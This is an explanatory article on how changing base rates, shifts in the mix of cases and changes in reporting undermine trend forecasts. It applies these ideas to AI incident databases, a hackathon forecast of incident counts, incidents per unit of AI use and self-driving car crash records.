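# Changing base rates in forecasts of AI capabilities and AI incidents

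## What a base rate is, and how it can change

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take a past rate or trend and carry it forward. An insurer counts last year's accidents involving AI systems and expects a similar number next year. A policy analyst fits a line to test scores and extends it to 2030. Much of the method's appeal is that neither forecaster needs a theory of why AI systems cause accidents or why the scores rise. The method generally misleads when the rate itself is changing. The error is hardest to notice when the change affects only one place, one kind of harm or one skill, so the total still looks steady.

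### Rates, exposure and reporting

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a defined class of past cases, which a forecaster uses as a starting point. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that the term covers two different things. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If a country tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past fifty years, 5% is a reasonable first guess for next year, but the outcome depends on political decisions rather than a random draw. AI accidents resemble the missile tests because companies, users and regulators influence how many occur, and all of them can change their behaviour.

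Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The rate per exposure is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Since no record contains every event, a third quantity matters as well: the reporting propensity, which is the share of real events that end up in a given record, for example a database of news stories. Multiplied together, the three give the number that a forecaster actually sees:

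reported events = exposure × rate per exposure × reporting propensity

The equation is true by definition, because exposure and the number of real events cancel out on the right-hand side. (A record that also contains duplicates or false reports would need a fourth factor.) It is useful because it separates three changes that can each raise the count. Suppose that people hold 50 million conversations a year with a chatbot, that 4 in every million end in some harm, and that one harmful conversation in ten reaches the record. That makes 200 harmful conversations and 20 reports. Reports rise to 40 if use doubles, but also if use stays flat and the share of conversations that end in harm doubles. They rise to 40 with no additional harm if journalists take a new interest in the subject and the record picks up twice the share of cases. Each of these changes calls for a different forecast, and a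 forecaster who sees only the count can't tell which one occurred.

The factors can also offset one another. If use grows by half while harm per conversation falls by a third, the count stays at 20, and a forecaster who looks only at the count may wrongly conclude that nothing is changing. If use then grows by half again but safety stops improving, the next count is 30.

### Drift, break and change of mix

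Anyone who extends a base rate assumes, usually implicitly, that the underlying process is stationary, meaning that its mean, spread and dependence over time do not change. Extending a trend requires the same assumption about the growth rate. Hendry and Pretis (2016), in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, regard stationarity as the exception in real-world data. When the distribution of outcomes changes, probabilities calculated in one period may not apply in another, and an event that used to happen once in a hundred years can start to happen once a decade.

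Hendry and Pretis distinguish slow evolution, such as the accumulation of knowledge, from sudden shifts, such as those that follow a war or a change of policy. Slow evolution corresponds to drift, a slow, continuing change in a rate or in a growth rate. Sudden shifts correspond to breaks, changes in level or slope at an identifiable date. British real wages had a break in 1945. By Hendry and Pretis's figures, they grew by 0.7% a year before then and by 1.8% a year afterwards. The average for the whole period from 1860 to 2014, 1.3%, is too high for the earlier years and too low for the later ones.

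An overall rate can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if the rate within each group stays the same. Suppose an AI assistant fails on 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. If 10% of its tasks are long, it fails on 2.9% of all tasks. If users come to trust it and give it more long tasks, so that half are long, it fails on 10.5%, even though it is as good at each kind of task as before.

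Demographers have long dealt with this problem because populations age. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) gives a formula in which the change in an average equals the average change within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' levels and the growth rates of their sizes. The covariance is positive when the groups with high levels also grow fastest. In the Netherlands between 1991 and 1997, changes in death rates at given ages lowered the overall death rate by 0.075 per thousand a year, while the changing age structure raised it by 0.087. The overall rate therefore rose by 0.012 per thousand a year, even though death rates at given ages were falling on average.

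Vaupel and Canudas Romo also say that errors in the data should be ruled out before considering either of these explanations. With AI incidents, the nearest equivalent is a change in how likely people are to report them. This is much harder to rule out than an error in a death register, because for most harms nobody has an independent count of the real events.

### Two harms in one total

A total can hide a change that is large from the beginning. In an invented example with constant growth rates, harm A causes 90 events in the first year and falls by 10% a year, while harm B causes 10 events in the first year and doubles every year.

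| Year | Harm A | Harm B | Total | Growth of total on previous year | Forecast from first year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 20 | 101 | 1% | 101 |
| 2 | 73 | 40 | 113 | 12% | 102 |
| 3 | 66 | 80 | 146 | 29% | 103 |
| 4 | 59 | 160 | 219 | 50% | 104 |

A forecaster who sees the totals for years 0 and 1 finds growth of 1% and expects about 104 events in year 4, but the actual total is 219. Neither harm's growth rate changed. The total's growth rate is an average of the two harms' growth rates, weighted by their size. In the first year the two nearly cancel, because nine tenths of −10% plus one tenth of +100% is 1%. The total then grows faster each year as B makes up more of it.

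In their work on population growth, Vaupel and Canudas Romo show that the growth rate of a total changes by the average change in its parts' growth rates, plus the variance of those rates. If each part grows at a different constant rate, the first term is zero and the variance is positive, so the total's growth rate must rise. For yearly steps, the rise equals the variance divided by one plus the current growth rate. In the example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.10², or 0.109. Dividing by 1.01 gives a rise of 10.8 percentage points, from 1% to 11.8%, as the table shows after rounding.

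A total's growth rate can therefore rise even while the growth rate of every part falls. Something close to this happened to world population in the late 1970s. Around the start of 1979, growth rates within countries were falling on average by 0.459 per 10,000 a year, but the variance in growth rates between countries added 0.787, so the world growth rate rose slightly. A few years later, the average decline was large enough to outweigh the effect of the variance.

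The error from ignoring the parts can be smaller than in the two-harm example. The course notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* describe one country of 200 million people growing at 0.75% a year and another of 50 million growing at 3.5%. Projected separately, they total 578.7 million after fifty years. Projected as one population at the initial combined rate of 1.3%, they total 478.9 million, about a sixth too few. The variance depends on the square of the gap between the growth rates, so a small gap matters much less than a large one. If two harms of equal size grow by 20% and 30% a year, the growth rate of their total rises by only about a fifth of a percentage point in the first year, and a forecaster loses little by treating them as one.

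Forecasting each harm from its own trend can also go wrong. With so few events, the first jump from 10 to 20 could be chance. If the forecaster keeps extending the doubling, the forecast for harm B reaches 2,560 events in year eight, but something will probably have slowed the growth by then.

### Why economic forecasts fail

Economists have been forecasting from trends for longer than AI researchers have, and many of their forecasts have been poor. Clements and Hendry have spent years studying why. They use "forecast failure" to mean forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or from an earlier forecast record. Consistently poor forecasts of a volatile series therefore don't count. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) argue that the main cause of forecast failure is a location shift, which is a change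 in the mean of a series from its previous value. "Location" is the statistical term for where the centre of a distribution lies.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows why forecast failure usually comes from a change in the long-run mean rather than from leaving out something important. It treats the outcome as a long-run mean, plus the effects of various influences, each measured as a deviation from its own average, plus chance. Leaving out one influence removes a term that averages zero, so the forecasts scatter more widely but are not too high or too low on average. That scatter is already visible in the fit to past data. If the long-run mean moves from θ to θ*, however, later forecasts miss by θ* − θ on average until the forecaster revises the mean, even if the model was perfect before the change.

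Clements and Hendry simulated two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both. In one run, they changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the error but kept the long-run means the same. The resulting series looked almost identical to the originals. In another run, they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, and the series changed drastically.

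Leaving a variable out of a model does no lasting damage to its forecasts while the variable's average stays the same, but does a great deal once that average changes. A model of the British money supply held up for almost a decade without including the interest paid on current accounts, which was zero. A legal change in 1984 then allowed such interest, which made holding money more attractive. The model went on to forecast falls in the real money stock while the stock was rising at its fastest rate on record. Similarly, leaving exposure out of a forecast of AI harms does no lasting damage until exposure starts to grow at a different pace.

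The theory also covers slow changes, which matter more for AI than a single jump does. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Castle and Hendry in the Economics Observatory, gives an example. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, predicted in one five-year forecast after another that productivity would return to its earlier rate of growth, but it did not. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 3.63 index points. A method that quickly replaces the old average with one from recent data would have cut it to 1.21. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method, because the change in this series lasted. In the two-harm example, the corresponding shift is in the mean growth rate, which rises from 1% to 50% while the forecaster keeps using 1%.

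### The case for keeping the base rate

Forecasters should not drop a base rate at the first sign of change, because most signs of change are noise. Suppose that events occur independently at a constant rate of 100 a year. The yearly count will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20, and will reach 115 or more in 7 or 8 years out of 100. A forecaster who sees 100 events and then 115, and assumes that the 15% growth will continue, will predict 175 events in year four, when the correct forecast is still 100. This error is smaller than that of the forecaster who missed harm B, but still too large to ignore.

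Castle and colleagues describe quick adaptation as a form of insurance. It avoids a long run of errors in the same direction after a break, but makes forecasts scatter more in ordinary times. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often breaks occur, how large they are, and how far ahead one is forecasting. Clements and Hendry cite a test of this on the forecasting model of Norway's central bank. Over a single horizon of twelve quarters, the bank's model did best, and a crude method that follows the latest changes did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three and assessed the forecasts for each part separately, the crude method came out ahead. Errors in the latest data are a particular problem for forecasters who adapt quickly, because an error looks exactly like a break until someone corrects it. Incident records are prone to such errors because reports often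 arrive months late.

Beck's rule is "If in doubt, don't throw the base rate out", but he adds that forecasters should ask whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, annual American inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was between zero and 20% depending on the period used. Most of those years were a poor guide to a pandemic, and inflation surged. Beck admits that he stayed too close to the base rate. The rule therefore protects against overreaction but makes forecasters late to adjust when conditions have changed. For rare, severe outcomes, that delay can distort the estimated probability far more than the average.

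Splitting a total into its parts has a similar limit, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer cases to estimate from. *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* adds that the groups may affect one another, and that separate projections can give an illusion of precision. Partial pooling is one compromise. It estimates each group's trend from both its own data and the other groups' trends, weighted by precision. A forecaster who applied it to harm B would only partly trust the trend suggested by the first doubling, and would trust it much more once the count had reached 40.

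## Forecasting the number of reported AI incidents

Real counts of AI incidents behave much like the invented example of harms A and B. Forecasters take these counts mainly from two public records, which are compiled in very different ways.

### Two records built from news

The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors check whether an AI system played a part and merge all reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Both harms and near misses count. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI considers these records reliable, but warns that they lean towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

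The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor covers many languages and has a broader scope than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, with a peak of 435 in January. That average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly rate in 2025, so a forecaster's base rate depends heavily on which record they use.

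In November 2024, the OECD replaced its monitor's older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it is still reclassifying earlier cases. Until it finishes, any difference between counts from before and after that date may reflect the new method as well as a change in harm. The OECD's description gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor identifies each day, about 10 and about 30.

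What counts as one incident is unclear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. In the AI Incident Database, one entry covers more than 8,000 users whom the messaging platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake, while AI-made political images and videos from Kosovo fill 14 entries.

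*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly review by one of the database's editors, explains how the Kosovo entries came about. Reports of manipulated media around an election led Atherton to the local press, and then to earlier cases that foreign media had largely ignored. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, and these include 14 of the 25 that the review groups under political influence operations. A forecaster who took that group's size as a trend would infer a surge in political manipulation, but much of the group reflects one editor's search. The total incident count does not show that reporting propensity rose in one country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

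### A forecast of the yearly total

In November 2025, participants in a forecasting hackathon modelled the database's yearly totals up to 2030. In their January 2026 revision, they project a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years.

The total comes from a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events. If μ is the expected number of incidents in a year, the model fixes the variance at the same value:

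variance = μ

With 300 expected incidents, the standard deviation is √300, or about 17, so chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 35. The hackathon model lets μ grow by a constant percentage each year, with a hinge in 2021 where the growth rate can change. In simplified form:

log μ = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021)

The last term is zero before 2021. The full model also allows the line to curve slightly, gives recent years more weight, and can rule out a fall in the first forecast year. Its median forecasts are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, which is growth of about 44% a year.

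Incidents are often not independent, however. A new image generator, or a search like the one in Kosovo, can add a dozen at once. A negative binomial model allows for this by treating the underlying rate as random:

variance = μ + αμ²

α measures how much the rate varies, and at α = 0 the formula is the Poisson formula. With an α of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, 300 expected incidents have a standard deviation of 69, compared with 17 under the Poisson model. The gap widens as counts grow, because the second term grows with the square of μ. At 1,902 expected incidents, the standard deviation is 428 instead of 44. The hackathon group checked its Poisson model against a negative binomial one, and used a negative binomial growth process in the simulations that produced its intervals.

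Neither formula helps after a lasting change in growth, because a larger variance only widens the interval around the same line.

Since 2025 was not over, the group estimated the year's total from the months so far. For example, if earlier years had on average reached 80% of their total by the end of October, 240 incidents by that date would imply 300 for the full year. This estimate tends to be too low because, as the group acknowledges, incidents enter the database late, so the counts for the latest months are less complete than those for earlier years. The group proposes measuring the delay from weekly snapshots of the database, which go back to March 2021.

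A separate model divides the total among seven risk domains. It uses multinomial logistic regression, which keeps each share between 0 and 100% and makes them add up to 100%. The model gives extra weight to domains that have recently surged. For more distant years, it pulls the shares towards their historical averages and towards each other. A final step converts the shares into counts and prevents any domain's count from falling over the forecast period.

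| Risk domain | 2023 | 2024 | Median for 2025 | Median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 39 | 83 | 76 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 31 | 40 | 64 | 419 |
| AI system safety and failures | 34 | 40 | 42 | 206 |
| Human–computer interaction | 7 | 10 | 30 | 190 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 19 | 26 | 37 | 181 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 12 | 30 | 123 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 5 | 4 | 20 | 82 |
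| Total | 149 | 215 | 302 | 1,902 |

(The domain medians do not add up exactly to the median total.) Some of these numbers probably reflect the rules more than the data. For example, the smallest domain jumps from 4 incidents to 20 in one year, while malicious use falls slightly right after more than doubling.

### How well the forecast has done

The group tested its model on 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time fitting it only to earlier years. It forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the actual counts were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scales up the three-year average by recent growth. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. All three of the model's forecasts were too low. A model that adapts too slowly to rising growth would produce this pattern, but three errors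 in the same direction would also happen by chance a quarter of the time.

The evidence for the intervals is weaker. The group wanted them to contain the true count 90% of the time, and adjusted a setting for growth uncertainty until they contained the counts for all three test years. Even without that adjustment, intervals that contain the true count only 70% of the time would contain all three about one time in three. The intervals also seem to get narrower relative to the forecast at longer horizons. One year ahead, their average relative width was 1.68, presumably as a multiple of the forecast. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of 0.66 times the median. Uncertainty about growth should compound over five years, so the 2030 interval is probably too narrow.

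The projected 6- to 11-fold rise also depends on a questionable starting point. The group divides the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, which it describes as the figure for 2025, but its own table lists 215 as the count for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. Starting from 302, the rise is roughly 4- to 8-fold.

That median was also too low, though only modestly. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 was 362, 20% above the forecast, but the two figures don't cover quite the same cases. For 2024, Stanford HAI has 233 incidents and the hackathon data has 215, probably because the group used only incidents with a risk label. Scaling 362 down in the same proportion gives 334, which is 11% above the forecast.

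The best available guide for 2026 is the pace at which editors add incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incidents for August to October 2025, and Atherton later covered 108 for the following three months. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, which were followed by 148 for May to July. By mid-November, the newest incident on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1828, up 210 from the July cutoff. Editors have therefore added incidents at a rate of about 590 a year since the start of February, well above the forecast of 438 for 2026.

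However, many of these incidents happened before 2026. Of the 122 numbered 1471 to 1592, 72 are dated 2026, 47 are dated earlier and three have no date. If the same proportion held for everything added since February, about 275 of the incidents added by mid-November would be from 2026, and more would follow as editors work through the backlog. The forecast of 438 is still plausible on these figures, and the higher rate of additions does not show that it was too low.

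### What the growth term cannot separate

The growth term in the model, b + c after 2021, describes reported incidents. Taking logarithms turns the product of their three factors into a sum:

growth of reports = growth of exposure + growth of rate per exposure + growth of reporting propensity

The yearly totals determine only the sum of the three parts, not the size of each. A forecaster with a good measure of use could include exposure as a known quantity, so that the growth term covered only the other two. Separating those two requires an independent count of real events, such as the mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars.

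The hinge is just as ambiguous, because it falls one year after the database opened and the steeper slope may partly reflect the project's growth. The hackathon group says its results forecast recorded incidents rather than harm, and adds that one person compiled half of the reports.

### Inside the total

The number of reported incidents in the hackathon data grew by 44% between 2023 and 2024. Malicious use incidents grew by 113%, while all other incidents combined grew by 20%. Malicious use made up only a quarter of incidents in 2023 but accounted for two thirds of the increase.

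A forecaster at the end of 2024 who extended the growth in total incidents would have expected 310 in 2025. Extending malicious use and other incidents separately gives 177 and 158, for a total of 335 and growth of 56%. Stanford HAI's counts rose by 55%. The match suggests that some of the acceleration was already visible in the separate counts a year earlier, but it is weak evidence for the method because it covers a single year and the split was chosen with hindsight. The same method gives about 7,700 cases of malicious use alone in 2030, four times the hackathon forecast for all domains.

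Reports also rose in some domains and fell in others. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that malicious use has risen eightfold since 2022, equivalent to doubling every year. Reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, whereas the hackathon's median forecasts had them rising by 60% and 42% respectively. The model correctly forecast an increase in human–computer interaction incidents, which include delusions linked to chatbots. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Closer scrutiny of AI in general can't easily explain the opposite trends, although a shift in interest between topics could.

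Booth's breakdown comes from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. MIT finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness declined over the same period. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents, and the share of incidents in which the harm was intentional has risen every year.

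This change in the mix matters because the two kinds of incident respond differently to technical progress. A more capable driving system should detect cyclists more reliably, but a more capable voice generator makes fraud easier. MIT cautions that its trends are only indicative, because reporting is voluntary and the classifier makes mistakes. According to MIT, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares eight language models with expert reviewers.

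The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly analyses the OECD's own monitor, sorting cases into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a declining share, and some rise and fall intermittently. The intermittent themes are especially hard to forecast with a model that gives extra weight to recent surges, because it will predict that a burst of coverage will continue just as the burst ends.

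A type of harm can make up a smaller share of incidents even as its count rises. In the hackathon data, misinformation fell from 21% of incidents in 2023 to 19% in 2024 while its count rose from 31 to 40. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news removes some of the effect of growing press interest, but much of that news concerns products and investment, so the share can fall because companies announce more, even if AI systems cause just as much harm per use.

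### Forecasting one sector

Forecasters have put probabilities on the number of cases in a narrower class. In *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the drug company Roche asked how many cases in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD monitor would show for February to May 2026. The same months had 59 cases in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

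Another rise of 75% would have meant 180 cases. On the day the question opened, the crowd put 7% on 75 to 104 cases, 72.5% on 105 to 134, 18.5% on 135 to 164, and only 2% on 165 or more. There were good reasons not to extend the trend. The monthly counts in 2025 were 18, 26, 27 and 32, so four months at the May 2025 level would give 128 cases without further growth. The OECD also changed its method between the 2024 and 2025 counts, which may have contributed to the rise.

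The crowd's confidence is harder to justify. If the expected count were known to be 120, a Poisson model would put about 83% probability on the range from 105 to 134, while a negative binomial model with an α of 0.05 would put only about 40% there. The crowd put 72.5% on that range, much closer to the Poisson figure, even though nobody knew the expected count. These are first-day forecasts, so they don't show how accurate the crowd later became.

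### Incidents per unit of use

None of these forecasts includes exposure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to add it in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They average four series into an index of incidents: cases from the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. They average five measures of use into a second index, giving double weight to business spending on access to models. The other measures include the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users and the number of tokens processed (the units of text that language models read and write). The baseline for each series is its own 2023 value, where one exists.

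Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. By these numbers, the "usage-to-incidents ratio" rose about fivefold, although the appendix twice refers to a decline in it.

Incidents per unit of use still fall in most of the checks. When Trout and colleagues remove any one series, the ratio ends between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. When they remove either one or two series, it falls in 44 of the 45 possible combinations. The exception removes both the public incidents and the lawsuits, so only company disclosures remain, and most of those have no usable figure for 2023.

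The size of the drop is much less certain, because the reporting biases have opposite effects. Media attention tends to increase the number of recorded incidents as AI spreads, which would make the true drop larger than 80%. But journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting outweighs the effect of media attention, in which case the true drop is smaller than 80%. If incidents had become only about a fifth as likely to be reported as in 2023, harm per use would not have changed.

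Companies that invest in detection find more violations, so their disclosures can rise even while harm per use falls. The disclosures also include blocked attempts and possible duplicate notices. Trout and colleagues argue that these inflate the incident index and make their estimate of the decline conservative. That is true only if blocked attempts and duplicates have become a larger share of disclosures, because a constant share cancels out when each series is divided by its own starting value.

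Token counts have grown partly because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a problem, so measuring usage in tokens exaggerates the drop in incidents per unit of use. Measuring usage by spending understates the drop, because the price per token at a given level of performance has fallen and the same money buys more use.

Trout and colleagues also compare harms with use within a single company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%, whereas the combined index fell by about 56% a year. The single-company comparison has its own detection bias, but it matches harms with use far better, and it gives much less reason to think that AI systems have become dramatically safer per use.

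If the combined index is even roughly right, the incident index nearly doubled each year because use grew by a factor of about 4.4 a year while incidents per unit of use fell by more than half. If use only doubles next year and incidents per unit of use keep falling at the same pace, incidents would decline by about 11%. If use keeps growing as before but incidents per unit of use stop falling, incidents would more than quadruple.

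## Self-driving cars: crash rates that differ by city and year

For self-driving cars, unlike most AI systems, forecasters can get both an official count of harmful events and a measure of exposure. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total miles once a year, and it penalises companies that don't. Forecasters can use these reports to check what a record built from news stories misses.

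*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares monthly counts of self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with the collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. It uses 75 incidents from the database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025.

### News reports against mandatory reports

The two series overlap from January 2019. In that period, the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports in a month. Abraham and colleagues say the overlap is 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

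The correlation between the two series is 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News coverage often comes late, so the group also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

The group then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The rules use the month's count, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the slope over three months. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of the 85 months, or 15.3%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

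kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, which depends on how often each series is in each phase, is 9.7% here. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Part of this poor result was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so their phase is "no evidenced occurrence". The official series is never in that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. Even if the two series had matched in all the other 39 months, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. The phase labels are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. A month with a single incident lies roughly 0.4 standard deviations above the average, and moving the threshold from just below that point to just above it switches 26 months between "mitigated"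 and "unmitigated".

The two records moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, then one of the two largest operators in California, struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company stopped its service. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news-based series, the average level was 0.37 standard deviations higher over the next six months than over the previous six, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. The rise is not statistically significant, but a forecaster who relied on the news record would have seen no sign that exposure had collapsed.

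### Finding the dates of change

Changepoint detection divides a series into segments with different levels. Abraham and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time), which looks for the set of break dates that minimises

squared deviations from each segment's own average + penalty × number of breaks

Without the penalty, the algorithm would put a break wherever two neighbouring months differ. Suppose the monthly counts are 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6. As one segment, they average 4, and their squared deviations sum to 24. A break after the third month reduces the sum to zero, so the algorithm accepts the break if the penalty is below 24. The algorithm is called "pruned" because it saves time by discarding dates that cannot be part of the best solution.

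With the same penalty for both series, the algorithm finds three breaks in the news-based series (February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024) and five in the official one (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024). Abraham and colleagues stress the three official breaks absent from the news-based series, but it is arguably also impressive that two of the three news-based breaks fall in the same month as an official one.

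That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The six different dates fall 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 70 months after January 2019. These are all multiples of five, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month, a common setting that saves computing time. That leaves 14 possible dates in a series of 74 months. If three breaks and five breaks fell on those dates at random, they would share two or more about one time in four. The five-month spacing may also explain why the official series breaks in August 2023, two months before Cruise stopped driving. When the group analysed Cruise's collisions separately, they found a break within three months of the suspension.

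The choice of penalty also matters. Abraham and colleagues chose the penalty for self-driving cars partly by how well the resulting breaks matched known events, so the match does not independently confirm the breaks.

The group also fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobserved state, such as "calm" or "crisis", generates each month's count. Each state has its own distribution of counts, and the probability of each state next month depends only on the current state. Fitting the model estimates these distributions, the probabilities of switching between states, and the probability that each month belonged to each state. Unlike PELT, the model can identify a return to an earlier state, which would suit an industry that moves in and out of crises.

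It did not work here because Abraham and colleagues fitted six states with normal distributions to a series that contains only five different values, 0 to 4. The distributions collapsed into spikes on the whole numbers, so a month's "state" is little more than a label for its count. They acknowledge this, but kept six states to match their six phases and suggest a Poisson version for future work.

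### Two forecasts from one series

Two other models of the news-based counts give different forecasts. The first is an ARIMA(0,1,1), a standard time-series model that describes the change from one month to the next:

change in count = this month's shock − 0.954 × last month's shock

A shock is the part of a month's count that the model did not expect. Since 95.4% of each shock disappears the following month, the model is equivalent to a simple updating rule:

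new forecast = old forecast + 0.046 × (latest count − old forecast)

The latest count, for February 2025, was 4 after correction for late reports. This was just over three more than the model predicted, but it raises the forecast by only about 0.15. The model predicts 0.8 incidents a month throughout the following year, which Abraham and colleagues describe as a return to the long-term average. The actual average since 2014 is about 0.6. The forecast is higher because the model gives half its weight to the most recent 15 months, when incidents were more frequent.

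The second model is a negative binomial regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant percentage. It shows an upward trend, with a rate ratio of 1.436 (p = 0.007). This ratio is for one standard deviation of time, which is about 37 months in a 128-month series. It therefore corresponds to growth of about 12% a year (95% interval about 3% to 22%), not 44%.

With the published coefficients, the regression forecasts about 14 incidents in the year after February 2025, and the ARIMA forecasts about 10. A single year of data could hardly show which is right, since chance alone moves a count of this size by three or four. After five years the gap is much larger, with the regression forecasting 1.9 incidents a month and the ARIMA 0.8. Both forecasts depend on the models' assumptions as well as the data. The ARIMA has no trend term, so it cannot forecast continued growth, and the regression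 assumes that any growth it estimates will continue at the same pace.

Abraham and colleagues also fit a straight line to the counts, with a slope of 0.006 incidents a month and a p-value of 0.775, and call it flat. Over 128 months, however, that slope adds up to a rise of almost 0.8 incidents a month, the same as in the regression. The counts scatter so little that the p-value should be below 0.01, so the published one is probably a mistake. The trend pointed downwards when the group counted incidents by report date instead of incident date. Reports came an average of 170 days after the incident.

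### Incidents per mile

Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, according to the state's mileage reports. The database has 39 incidents for that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 per month, which over four years would be a fall of 1.1, or about two thirds of the average rate. Abraham and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that growing use, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents.

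They may be right, but the regression doesn't establish it. The p-value is 0.274, so a series with no trend would show a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. The implied 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.065 incidents per million miles each month to a rise of about 0.019. If that rise continued for four years, the rate would increase by about 0.9 incidents per million miles.

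The miles are also all Californian, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions, as the group notes. When a company starts driving in Texas, its crashes there add to the incident count, but its miles there do not add to the mileage. This mismatch grows as services spread beyond California and could hide a real improvement. The mileage reports come from companies' testing programmes, so they may also leave out some commercial driving within the state. Some of the incidents did not involve an autonomous car. Of the three that the group rates as most serious, one concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

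Abraham and colleagues cautiously compare the 1.67 incidents with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. This comparison mixes units, a problem that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explains on its public safety pages. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts a crash against only its own car's miles, so the human figure should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

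### The same cars against different benchmarks

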